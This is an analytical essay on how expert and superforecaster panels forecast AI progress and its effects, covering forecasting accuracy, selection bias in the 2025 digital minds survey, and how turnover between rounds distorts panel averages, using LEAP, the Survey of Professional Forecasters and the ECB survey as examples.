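Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, and experts did so by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The AI and climate experts were different people, but both groups of experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

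The Institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their forecasts of long-run risks, and found correlations close to zero. This rules out a strong link between accuracy and long-run views, but not a moderate one. With all 169 participants, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.22. Scores from 38 questions also depend a lot on luck, which weakens any measured correlation. If half of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and long-run views would appear as about 0.21, and the test would miss it more than a fifth of the time.

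LEAP's public sample had taken part in earlier forecasting studies. Murphy and colleagues compared members who had been accurate in those studies with members who had not, to test whether careless answers explained why the public expected slower AI progress than experts. Neither group consistently expected more progress than the other, which suggests that careless answers were not the reason. The result also means that an organiser who kept only the most accurate members of the public would get much the same forecasts of AI. The result is weaker evidence about experts, whose knowledge of AI may affect both their accuracy and what they expect.

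### LEAP forecasts that events have overtaken

Some of LEAP's forecasts for the end of the decade are already out of date. In the fourth wave, from November to December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the system had solved five, compared with about two in the 14% forecast. A difference of three problems is weak evidence about the forecasters' accuracy, although the error is in the same direction as in the other LEAP results below.

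The table adds outcomes reported in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. METR, a research organisation, measures the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes 80% of the time.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
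| Time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The errors are largest for tests of what AI can do and smaller for its use at work. Todd adds that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there have been none. The cautious forecasts have so far been accurate on the outcomes closest to the EEAI survey's subject.

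### Todd's scoring of researchers, superforecasters and company leaders

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He thinks only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only a little, since events they expected within six months took six to 18 months. In the December 2024 survey, machine learning researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, although checking the proof may take years.

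His choice of measures favours people who expected fast progress. He scores five of his own LEAP forecasts, three of which are about performance on tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, and that AI does much worse on messy real work. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of research task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. If Naam is right, forecasters who underestimated test scores may have been more accurate about how well AI does useful work.

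Other forecasts of test scores also did better than Todd's examples. In a survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. The median was 12.6 points too low for a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low for one of hacking skill. Those respondents were forecasting only one year ahead, whereas LEAP's largest misses were forecasts for 2030. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed in 2023 the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of machine learning authors and judged the forecasts about right overall.

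How accurate company leaders appear depends heavily on which of their statements are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions about AI, and by August 2026 it had settled five. The one that came true predicted a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four that failed came from company leaders, including Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger collects "the loudest" predictions, which are more likely than most to fail, and it also grades them more strictly than Todd does. If an event happens a year late, the ledger counts the prediction as a failure, while Todd would consider it slightly too optimistic.

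Todd has a stake in the answer. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He joined LEAP that August, so he is also comparing himself with his fellow panelists. He reports his own errors, including a forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. These errors don't weaken his argument, because they show that even someone known for forecasting fast progress underestimated it. The outcomes are public, and his ranking of the groups on AI tests agrees with the XPT results, but his broader claim about "AI progress" is less secure.

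### From short-run accuracy to 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute says it looks forward to identifying LEAP's most accurate forecasters on questions like the programming one and seeing what they believe about other topics. Sarma and colleagues recommend holding tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead and keeping a running record for each type of forecaster. They call extending this approach to long-range questions an open problem.

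One difficulty is that the record is short. Suppose one forecaster is better than another by 0.2 standard deviations of the difference between their scores on a typical question. After 38 independent questions, the better one will be ahead about 89% of the time. If results on any two questions have a correlation of 0.2, the 38 questions are worth only

38 / (1 + 37 × 0.2) ≈ 4.5

independent ones, and the better forecaster will be ahead only 66% of the time. The record will grow, since LEAP asks new questions every month and more of the XPT's questions have answers in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which the XPT's experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

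Forecasting skill persists, at least over shorter periods. Superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a US government tournament, or by doing very well on a public forecasting site. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that they stayed accurate for several years afterwards. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead. These findings support expecting accuracy to carry over from one year to the next, but forecasts for 2050 look more than 20 years ahead.

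A larger difficulty is that errors in AI forecasts tend to be correlated. The same few language models produced the results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, so anyone who underestimated the models was wrong on all three. If we start with equal trust in the XPT's experts and superforecasters, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave to each outcome. If the four AI outcomes were independent, the odds would rise to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. If all four reflected a single surprise, it would be reasonable to multiply by the typical ratio only once, which gives about 3 to 1. The table applies the resulting weights to the groups' median probabilities of economic growth above 15% in some year before 2100, which were 25% for the experts and 2.5% for the superforecasters.

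| Evidence used | Weight on experts | Weighted chance of growth above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| All resolved questions, on which the groups were about equal | 50% | 14% |
| The four AI outcomes, as a single surprise | 74% | 19% |
| The four AI outcomes, as independent | 98% | 25% |

Anyone who weights forecasters by past accuracy must decide which questions to count and how much those questions overlap. These decisions change the combined forecast by 11 points, about as much as changing the quota of experts would.

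Supporters of accuracy weighting can reply that forecasters have underestimated AI progress more than once. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on tests, including MATH. The XPT's forecasts followed in 2022 and LEAP's in 2025, so forecasters had time to learn from each miss, and those who did deserve some credit. Todd attributes his early errors to doubting that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and says his forecasts improved once he stopped assuming a partial return to the older trend.

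But a long run of fast progress also rewards people who always expect it. Suppose one forecaster always predicts a gain of 30 points a year on every test and another always predicts 10. While the real gain is 28, the first wins on every test, however many there are. If the gain falls to 12, the second starts to win. Neither has learned anything about when progress will slow, which matters a great deal for a forecast of 2050. An organiser could partly correct for this by also scoring people on questions where little changed. The XPT shows why, since its experts and superforecasters ranked in opposite orders for accuracy on AI and on climate technology.

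Accuracy in forecasting AI test results may also reflect beliefs about the pace of AI progress, whereas the economists in the EEAI survey disagreed mainly about AI's economic effects. If the economists who forecast those results accurately tend to think rapid progress more likely, selecting them would change the survey's rapid-scenario forecast of labour force participation in 2050 by less than two points, towards a smaller effect on work.

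Accuracy on questions about growth, hiring and wages over the next few years would be a better basis for choosing forecasters. Forecasters with a good record on these questions could still be wrong about 2050 if AI's effects arrive suddenly, but the questions would at least test economists' beliefs about the economy. They would be much less useful for judging forecasts of extinction. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which reprints the earlier essay with a new introduction, makes a similar distinction. Its two authors, one of whom advises LEAP, favour quantitative forecasts in general, but not of extinction from AI.

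### AI systems as panel members

AI systems are now accurate enough to be candidates for a panel. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best models appeared to beat the general crowd but did clearly worse than a group of experts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of forecasting questions. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times.

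Neither result settles the comparison. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the scores were statistically indistinguishable, and likens the tournaments to exhibition matches. Its author works with an AI forecasting company. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in 2024, while AI developers can make many attempts, often on data-heavy questions that suit computers. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work, but these facts about the design can be checked.

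The evidence is weakest for the kinds of question in the EEAI survey. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did much worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected improvement but thought the systems were still worse than the best superforecasters. Cassi, a British company, told him it already sells conditional forecasts to institutions, which shows that there is demand for them but not that they are accurate. AI systems have also shared people's errors about AI. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

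Shared errors limit how much AI members can improve a panel's forecast. If ten copies of one model have errors with a correlation of 0.9, averaging them reduces the expected squared error of a single copy by only 9%, whereas averaging two equally accurate people with unrelated errors would halve it. Copies cost almost nothing, so an organiser who counted each one as a member could move a panel's median to the model's forecast. It would be safer to give each separately built system one vote, and to check whether including it improves the human aggregate on past questions, as Budescu and Chen did with people. The systems' inputs also include news, including reports of what human panels expect, so their agreement with LEAP would not be independent support for it.

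If a panel is meant to describe what economists believe, there is no reason to include an AI system, because it is not an economist. If the aim is prediction, the organiser could publish AI forecasts as a separate group. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that uses only AI forecasters, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. They put the chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They also forecast smaller disasters, such as the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Comparing these forecasts with events could show whether the systems judge smaller AI disasters well, but using that record to assess their forecasts of a billion deaths by 2050 raises the same problems as it does for human forecasters.

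## A small specialist panel: the 2025 survey on digital minds

Nobody has a track record of predicting whether computers will have feelings, because no forecast on the subject has ever been resolved. The field is also too small to have a neutral list of experts. Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad faced both problems in February and March 2025, when they asked 67 people when "digital minds" would exist and how society would respond. In their report, *Futures with Digital Minds*, the median probability of digital minds existing by 2040 is 40%, but the medians for different types of expert range from 15% to about 50%.

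### Who took part

Caviola and Saad's *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (2025) defines a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, such as feeling pain or hearing a sound. It could be an AI system or a simulation of a brain. Under this definition, an AI system that does nearly all economically useful work is not a digital mind unless it also has experiences. Participants were to count only digital minds that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. The questionnaire begins with a short test of the definition.

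People who think computers can't have experiences have little reason to make a career of studying digital minds, so a list of specialists will tend to leave them out. The concern Sarma and colleagues mention, that optimists are overrepresented among AI researchers, is therefore stronger here. There are also few specialists of any kind, as Caviola said in the PRISM podcast episode *A Future with Digital Minds?* He and Saad widened the search to people in neighbouring fields who had a reasonable understanding of what digital minds are and why they might matter. They found participants through research groups, academic networks, AI policy organisations and their own professional contacts, and wrote to people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare.

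The 67 participants were 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, scientists and social scientists, 7 forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad do not report how many people they invited in each group, so readers cannot calculate each group's response rate or weight the answers to match the mix of people invited.

Most participants had ties to the online communities where people discuss effective altruism and AI safety. The median rating of that connection was 7 on a scale from 1 to 7, so at least 27 of the 52 who answered chose the maximum. Only two participants worked in industry, although the panel expected companies to produce most of the early digital minds.

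Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. They wanted informed arguments more than a representative poll, and consider the written comments the most valuable part of the results. The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. Saad puts it at around 60%, according to a post about the results, and Caviola told PRISM that his own estimates are perhaps slightly lower than the panel's.

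### What they forecast

Participants gave a median probability of 4.5% that the first digital mind would exist by 2025, 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. For most of the social questions, they had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system created by 2040, and describe the following ten years.

| Forecast for ten years after the first digital mind | Median |
|---|---|
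| Citizens who believe digital minds exist | 60% |
| Citizens who support basic protection from harm for them | 50% |
| Citizens who also support civil rights for them | 30% |
| Chance that their rights become a top-five contentious issue in US politics | 37.5% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 of them persistently claim to have good or bad experiences | 88% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 of them persistently claim to deserve civil rights | 70% |

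Every question was optional. The opening question, about whether digital minds are possible, was answered by 66 people, but only 50 or 51 answered the questions about public opinion and politics. If sceptics were more likely to skip questions that assumed an early digital mind, they are less represented in the social forecasts than in the forecasts of dates. Caviola and Saad could check this by comparing the dates given by people who answered the later questions with those given by people who skipped them.

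The mix of groups also affects the forecast for 2040. Weighting the five groups' medians by group size gives 41%, close to the published 40%. The same rough method gives 37% without the digital minds researchers, and 25% for a panel with equal numbers of forecasters and academics from philosophy, science and social science.

### Guessing what one's own group will say

After giving their own forecasts, participants guessed the other group members' median answer to the question about 2040. Caviola and Saad based part of the pay on the accuracy of these guesses, so participants had a reason to think about who else was taking part. The table compares each group's average guess with its actual median.

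| Group | Average guess | Actual median | Actual minus guess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds research | 42% | 50.5% | +8.5 |
| AI research and policy | 32% | 50% | +18 |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 33.2% | 35% | +1.8 |
| Forecasting | 30.4% | 15% | −15.4 |
| No specific expertise | 32% | 31.5% | −0.5 |

The AI research and policy group had the largest error, and the only statistically significant one (p = 0.01). Caviola and Saad suggest several possible explanations. Participants may have thought they had special insight that their peers lacked, or that other people were too conservative. Professional pressure may stop people from voicing early dates, so everyone underestimates how common such views are. Or the survey may have attracted people who expect early dates, and participants may not have allowed enough for this.

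Another possibility is that participants pictured the wrong group. They chose their own category from a short list, and someone who ticked "AI research or AI policy" may have imagined typical machine learning researchers, even though many others who ticked it probably came from AI safety organisations. That would also be a selection effect they failed to expect.

To see what the guesses can establish, let F be the median forecast of everyone who could have belonged to a group, P the median of those who took part, and G their average guess. The selection effect is P − F. Participants' guesses can differ from F because they allow for a tilt in the panel (a), or because they are mistaken about what their field thinks (e). So G = F + a + e, and

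P − G = (P − F) − a − e

For the AI group, the left side is 18 points. The other quantities are unknown, and very different combinations of them fit the same result:

| Possible explanation | Field's median (F) | Allowance for tilt (a) | Mistake about the field (e) | Selection effect (P − F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tilt that nobody expected | 32% | 0 | 0 | +18 |
| A larger tilt, partly expected | 20% | +12 | 0 | +30 |
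| No tilt, but colleagues keep early dates to themselves | 50% | 0 | −18 | 0 |
| A panel more cautious than its field | 60% | 0 | −28 | −10 |

The 18-point error is therefore a reason to suspect selection, but it doesn't show the size of the effect or, with certainty, its direction. Selection is also possible when the guesses are accurate. If the academics from philosophy, science and social science had been 20 points above their field and had expected a tilt of 18 points, their guesses would still have been nearly right.

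Their accuracy may also be partly luck. The average guesses differ by only 12 points across the five groups, while the actual medians differ by more than 35. Participants in most groups seem to have guessed about a third, whoever their peers were, and the accurate groups were those whose median happened to be near that figure.

On a second question, about the share of citizens who will believe that digital minds exist, members of the AI group guessed on average that their group would answer 53.9%, and its actual median was 57.5%. The group was therefore not generally poor at predicting its own members' answers, and its large error was specific to dates. This is consistent with a panel selected for people who expect early dates, and also with a profession whose members are reluctant to say they expect them.

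Caviola and Saad could separate some of these explanations by asking participants to predict two sets of answers instead of one: those of the other participants and those of everyone on a named list of researchers. The difference between the predictions would show how far participants expect the panel's views to differ from the field's. Surveying a random sample from that list, with a high response rate, would then show what researchers in the field think.

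### How little seven people can show

Chance could account for part of these errors. If answers within the AI group had a standard deviation of 25 points, the median of 18 answers would typically vary by about 7 points between random samples.

The forecasters' result is much less certain, because their median of 15% is the fourth of only seven answers. If the seven were a random sample of all forecasters, the chance that all their answers fell on the same side of the true median would be 2 × (½)⁷, or 1.6%. The range from the lowest answer to the highest would therefore contain the true median 98.4% of the time. Leaving out the lowest and highest answers reduces this to 87.5%, so a 95% interval has to span all seven. With 18 people, it can run from the fifth-lowest answer to the fifth-highest.

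The forecasters' low median suggests that the recruitment did not push every group towards early dates. But it does not show that forecasters in general are more sceptical about digital minds than AI specialists.

### Comparisons with other panels

Caviola argued in the PRISM interview that the sample might not be biased, because a separate survey of 582 AI researchers gave similar results. He said that survey had "no selection effect" because he, Noemi Dreksler and others had found the researchers through publications at NeurIPS and other AI venues. The median AI researcher gave a 25% chance of AI systems with subjective experience by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The digital minds panel's figures were 28% for 2034, estimated by drawing a straight line between its figures for 2030 and 2040, and 65% for 2100.

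Inviting people from a list of publications does remove the organisers' own contacts from the process. It doesn't remove selection by those who decide whether to reply. The definitions also differed, since the digital minds panel could count only systems with at least a human capacity for welfare. Caviola himself was "pretty sure" that a lower standard would have raised his panel's estimates. If so, the panel would have been above the AI researchers on the same question, as a tilt towards early dates would predict. (Including brain simulations works the other way, but participants thought machine learning systems were likely to come first.)

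Another comparison suggests a larger tilt. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites a survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers that was mainly about consciousness in infants. One question asked which groups contain some conscious members, and 97 respondents (39%) selected future AI systems. In the digital minds survey, 58 of 66 participants (88%) thought it at least 50% likely that a digital mind would ever exist. The questions are too different for the 49-point gap to measure selection, particularly because the infant survey had no "don't know" option. But people who believe in conscious AI have no special reason to answer a survey about infants, so this kind of survey is a useful check in a field without a neutral list to sample from.

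### Comparing those who replied with those who did not

An older study of a small field went further by publishing a comparison of its participants with the people who declined. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see anonymous summaries of the group's answers between rounds. They asked which questions and methods researchers who forecast AI should prioritise. They identified only 32 suitable experts, of whom six replied to the invitation and nine more replied after a reminder.

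With so few people, the organisers could look up everyone's employer and publications. The table's last two rows cover only those who had published on the topic. (A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least h citations each.)

| Trait | Replied (15) | Did not reply (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 5 | 7 |
| Government | 2 | 0 |
| Industry | 4 | 4 |
| Non-profit organisations | 4 | 6 |
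| Had published on the topic | 10 | 17 |
| Median citations | 1,195 | 2,088 |
| Median h-index | 11 | 12 |

The clearest difference is that all five people who had not published on the topic replied. If replies had been unrelated to publishing, the chance of this would have been about 1.5%, although this difference was picked out from several traits and so deserves some caution. All five had helped to develop forecasting platforms such as prediction markets. Because the survey partly concerned which forecasting methods deserve priority, their presence could have directly affected the results. Comparing their ratings with those of the other respondents would show whether it did.

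Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought the respondents were generally representative of those invited, but acknowledged that self-selection probably affected the results. The comparison supports the claim that the two groups were similar in employers and academic standing. It can't establish that they held similar opinions, because two researchers with the same employer and h-index may disagree completely about what matters. It also provides no information about experts the organisers never identified.

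A similar comparison could reveal more about the digital minds survey, because many people in the field have published their opinions. Caviola and Saad could ask independent readers to classify the published work of everyone they invited as sympathetic to the idea of conscious computers, sceptical or neutral, and then compare the three groups' reply rates. This would test whether people's views on the survey's subject were related to whether they replied. It would leave out people who have never published a view, and the organisers would have to protect the anonymity they promised, for instance by releasing only the totals.

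### Recruitment by referral

In small fields, survey organisers often ask participants to suggest others. Caviola and Saad asked people to send them the names of suitable participants instead of forwarding the questionnaire. This let them turn down unsuitable people and kept the survey from spreading through mailing lists. Their report does not give the number of people recruited this way.

Referral can narrow a panel even when the first invitations are nearly balanced. Suppose a field is evenly divided between people who expect digital minds soon and sceptics, and 60% of the first participants are in the "soon" camp. Everyone suggests one new person, who belongs to their own camp 80% of the time. The new names are then 56% from the "soon" camp:

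0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

If people in that camp are twice as likely as sceptics to accept, they make up 72% of the first round of recruits. Their share rises to 77% in the second round and 80% in the third. If participants suggested people from both camps equally, the difference in acceptance alone would make that share 67% in every round.

People who know each other also tend to have read the same work and heard the same arguments. If the 67 participants came in clusters of six acquaintances, and answers within a cluster had a correlation of 0.3, their average forecast would be only as precise as one from

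67 / (1 + 5 × 0.3) ≈ 27

unconnected people.

Asking for names of people who disagree, as the LEAP researchers did, helps with the first problem. Organisers should also record how they found each participant and publish the forecasts separately for each recruitment method. In the digital minds survey, it would be most useful to compare the people Caviola and Saad found by searching publications with those they reached through professional contacts or suggestions. If the second group gave much earlier dates than the first within the same profession, the organisers' network would be affecting the result, and they could search more widely before the next survey.

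## Panels whose members change between rounds

If Caviola and Saad repeated their survey, some of the original 67 participants would not answer and new people would take their place. The new median could then differ from the old one even if nobody had changed their mind.

Suppose five forecasters predict annual growth of 2%, 2.5%, 3%, 4% and 6%. The median is 3% and the mean is 3.5%. In the next round, all five hold the same views, but the two most optimistic don't take part. The median and mean of the remaining three forecasts are both 2.5%. A reader who saw only the medians and means could conclude that forecasters had become more pessimistic.

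### Separating revisions from turnover

With the individual answers, an analyst can split a change in the mean exactly. Call people who answered both rounds stayers, people who answered only the first leavers (even if they come back later), and people who answered only the second joiners. Let S₁ and S₂ be the stayers' mean forecasts in the two rounds, L₁ the leavers' mean in the first, and J₂ the joiners' mean in the second. If leavers were a share l of the first round and joiners are a share j of the second, then

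change in the mean = (S₂ − S₁) + j(J₂ − S₂) − l(L₁ − S₁)

The three terms are the stayers' revisions, the effect of joiners and the effect of leavers. In the example, the stayers revised nothing and nobody joined, so the whole change came from the leavers. They were 40% of the first round, and their mean forecast of 5% was 2.5 percentage points above the stayers' mean. Their absence therefore lowered the panel's mean by 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 point.

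Turnover can also hide a real change. If each of the three forecasters who answered both rounds had raised their forecast by one point, the published mean would have stayed at 3.5%, even though all three had become more optimistic.

Changes in the median can't be split as simply, but the analyst can compare the stayers' first-round median with their second-round median. In the original example, both are 2.5%.

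### Turnover among professional forecasters

Economists have studied this problem in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. In February 2008, the Bank announced that forecasters expected annualised growth of 0.7% in the current quarter, down from 2.2% three months earlier. Engelberg, Manski and Williams point out in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (working paper 2009, journal article 2011) that the two figures came from different groups. Of the 48 people in the earlier survey, six did not answer the later one, and eight others joined. They write that, at the extreme, six optimists could have been replaced by eight pessimists.

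Even that extreme case probably could not explain most of the fall. It assumes that the 42 stayers kept their forecasts, every leaver had been more optimistic than all of them, and every joiner was more pessimistic than all of them. If the published figures are medians, the median would then have moved from between the 24th and 25th lowest of the stayers' forecasts to between the 17th and 18th. Forecasts usually cluster near the middle, so a shift of seven places is unlikely to account for 1.5 percentage points.

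To see how much turnover matters in general, the researchers examined inflation forecasts from 1992 to 2006. A total of 140 people took part, with about 34 answering each quarter. On average, nine people had dropped out and ten had joined since the survey a year earlier, so about 25 had answered both. Some absences were temporary. Between a person's first and last survey, someone who skipped a quarter had a 50% chance of answering the next one, compared with 83% for someone who had answered.

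This turnover can do harm because some differences between forecasters last for years. Panel members give a probability for each of ten ranges of inflation, from which the researchers calculated each person's median forecast and interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the distribution, a measure of uncertainty). The correlation between a person's uncertainty in one survey and in a later one was 0.59 after one year and still 0.55 after four. For median forecasts, it fell from 0.48 after one year to 0.11 after four. A panel that loses its most uncertain members will therefore look more confident for a long time.

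The effect on the aggregates followed the same pattern. The researchers compared the yearly change among everyone who answered with the change among only those who stayed on the panel. The two series were almost identical for the median inflation forecast, but they sometimes moved in opposite directions for uncertainty. In 1998–1999 and 2001–2002, those who stayed became more certain while the full panel appeared to become less certain.

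Engelberg and colleagues recommend following individual forecasters instead of the aggregate. In one chart, they draw an arrow from each person's forecast before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to their forecast afterwards. Nearly all the arrows point towards lower growth, but some people became more certain and others less. A change in the panel's median could not show that nearly everyone lowered their growth forecast or that changes in certainty were mixed.

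For readers who still want a single number, the researchers suggest using a fixed group, such as everyone who answered both surveys. Including everyone who answered at least one survey makes the group larger but requires an assumption about the missing answers, for example that no absent person's forecast changed by more than the largest change among people who answered both. The result is then a range instead of a single figure.

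Fixed groups work best over short periods. In 2004, the Bank's staff considered creating a panel of people who had answered every survey since the start of 1999, but found that no one had.

### Estimating what an absent forecaster would have said

Following individual forecasters doesn't help a central bank that needs one combined forecast every quarter. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani, Zhang and McAlinn, 2026) addresses this problem for the European Central Bank's survey, in which more than 130 forecasters have taken part.

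The usual approach is to average whichever forecasts arrive, so a change in who responds can change the apparent risk of high inflation as well as the central forecast. Suppose three forecasters expect inflation of 2%, 2% and 5%, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The average of their distributions has a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the third forecaster skips a round, the mean falls to 2% and the standard deviation to 0.5 points, so high inflation looks very unlikely even though no one has received any news.

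Organisers can instead fill the gap with the absent person's last forecast or the average of their past forecasts. Both methods put an old number into a new survey, so if inflation jumps while someone is away, their old forecast holds down the combined figure.

Johnson and colleagues treat the absent person's forecast as an unknown quantity and infer it from the forecasts that did arrive. For example, suppose forecasters A and B have equal weight, and normally expect 2% and 3%. Their forecasts vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.8. When B is absent, the best estimate of B's forecast is

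3 + 0.8 × (A's forecast − 2)

The combined forecast was 2.5% in the previous round, when both forecasters answered as usual. The table shows what happens when B skips the next round.

| Treatment of B's absence | If A stays at 2% | If A rises to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Drop B | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Repeat B's last forecast | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Infer B's forecast from A's | 2.5% | 4.3% |

Dropping B lowers the combined forecast by half a point even when A's forecast has not changed. Repeating B's last forecast avoids this, but assumes that whatever made A more worried would not have affected B. Inferring B's forecast from A's transfers most of B's weight to A, because the combined forecast becomes 0.7 + 0.9 × A's forecast. If the two forecasters' answers were less closely related, less of the weight would go to A and more to the constant. Inferring B's forecast also widens the range of the combined forecast,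 because an inferred answer is less certain than a real one.

When a forecaster joins, the method adjusts the constant and everyone else's weights so that the arrival itself does not change the combined forecast. The method is Bayesian. It starts with a probability distribution for each weight and updates it as actual inflation figures come in. A newcomer can start with zero weight or an equal share, and a returning forecaster can resume their old weight. These choices made little difference to the results.

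### How much the method gained

The researchers tested the method on 57 quarters of forecasts for inflation one year ahead. Its typical error (the root mean squared error) was 7–8% smaller than that of a simple average of whoever answered. Repeating people's last forecasts gave an error 3% larger than the simple average's, and using their past averages gave an error 5% larger.

The improvement in the full probability distributions was greater. The method assigned about 1.8 times as much probability density to the actual inflation rate as the simple average did, taking the geometric mean across quarters. Most of this gain came during the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed. In the middle of the test period, the method did worse than the simple average.

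It is unclear how much of the gain comes from handling absences correctly, because the method also learns from past errors and, during the inflation surge, shifted much of the weight from the forecasters to the constant. Comparing it with a version that learns the same way but treats absences more crudely would have isolated the effect. Johnson and colleagues reasonably left this comparison out because it would have required filling in many missing forecasts.

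The results also depend on how similar the researchers assume the forecasters are. They used the same correlation for every pair of forecasters, 0.99 in the main results, instead of estimating which forecasters resemble each other. With a correlation of zero, the typical error for inflation was 13–16% larger than the simple average's. For unemployment, zero was the best choice and cut the error by 30–38%. An organiser setting up a new panel would not know which value to use.

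The researchers also limited the main test to the 16 forecasters who answered most often. When they included 20, the improvement in the typical error for inflation shrank to 2–4%. An AI panel with a year of monthly surveys and few resolved questions has much less data for learning weights, so the method is more useful there as a warning about simple averages than as a ready-made replacement for them.

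### When absence does no harm

Apart from ordinary sampling error, the averages of whoever answered each round are safe to compare if new members are drawn at random from a stable population and people's decisions to skip or leave are unrelated to their forecasts. Engelberg and colleagues found no evidence for either condition in the American survey. The Bank's staff guessed that people skipped rounds because of workload and holidays, but nobody had checked.

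In the European survey, people who answered more often tended to make smaller errors, so participation does not look random. Rich and Tracy also found systematic differences among the survey's participants in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same* (2021).

Measuring a change in views requires a weaker condition. The stayers' average revision is correct for everyone in the first round if the leavers would have revised their forecasts by the same amount on average. It doesn't matter whether the leavers had always been more optimistic, because a constant difference cancels out. If the condition fails, the error is

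l × (stayers' revision − leavers' unseen revision)

For example, a quarter of the panel might leave between rounds while the remaining members raise their forecasts by one point. If those who left would have kept their forecasts the same, the full panel's average would have risen by 0.75 points, so the remaining members' revision overstates the change by 0.25 points.

When people's first answers or recorded traits explain both who leaves and how views change, the analyst can give more weight to stayers who resemble the leavers. This fails if people leave because their opinions changed, as when an economist stops answering after losing confidence in their own forecasts of AI. Johnson and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because it assumes that absent people's views keep their usual relationship to everyone else's.

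### LEAP's repeated question

Murphy and colleagues report that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of LEAP's first three monthly surveys. The table compares how many people answered LEAP's second wave, in August and September 2025, with how many answered the economic survey in February 2026.

| Group | Wave 2 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 63 | 51 | −19% |
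| Economists | 60 | 54 | −10% |
| Industry and policy | 154 | 126 | −18% |
| Superforecasters | 58 | 55 | −5% |
| General public | 1,022 | 706 | −31% |

The mix of professions hardly changed, with economists rising from 22% to 23% of the experts. Any distortion is therefore more likely to come from which members of each profession left. These are net figures, so they would not show if one person left and another took their place.

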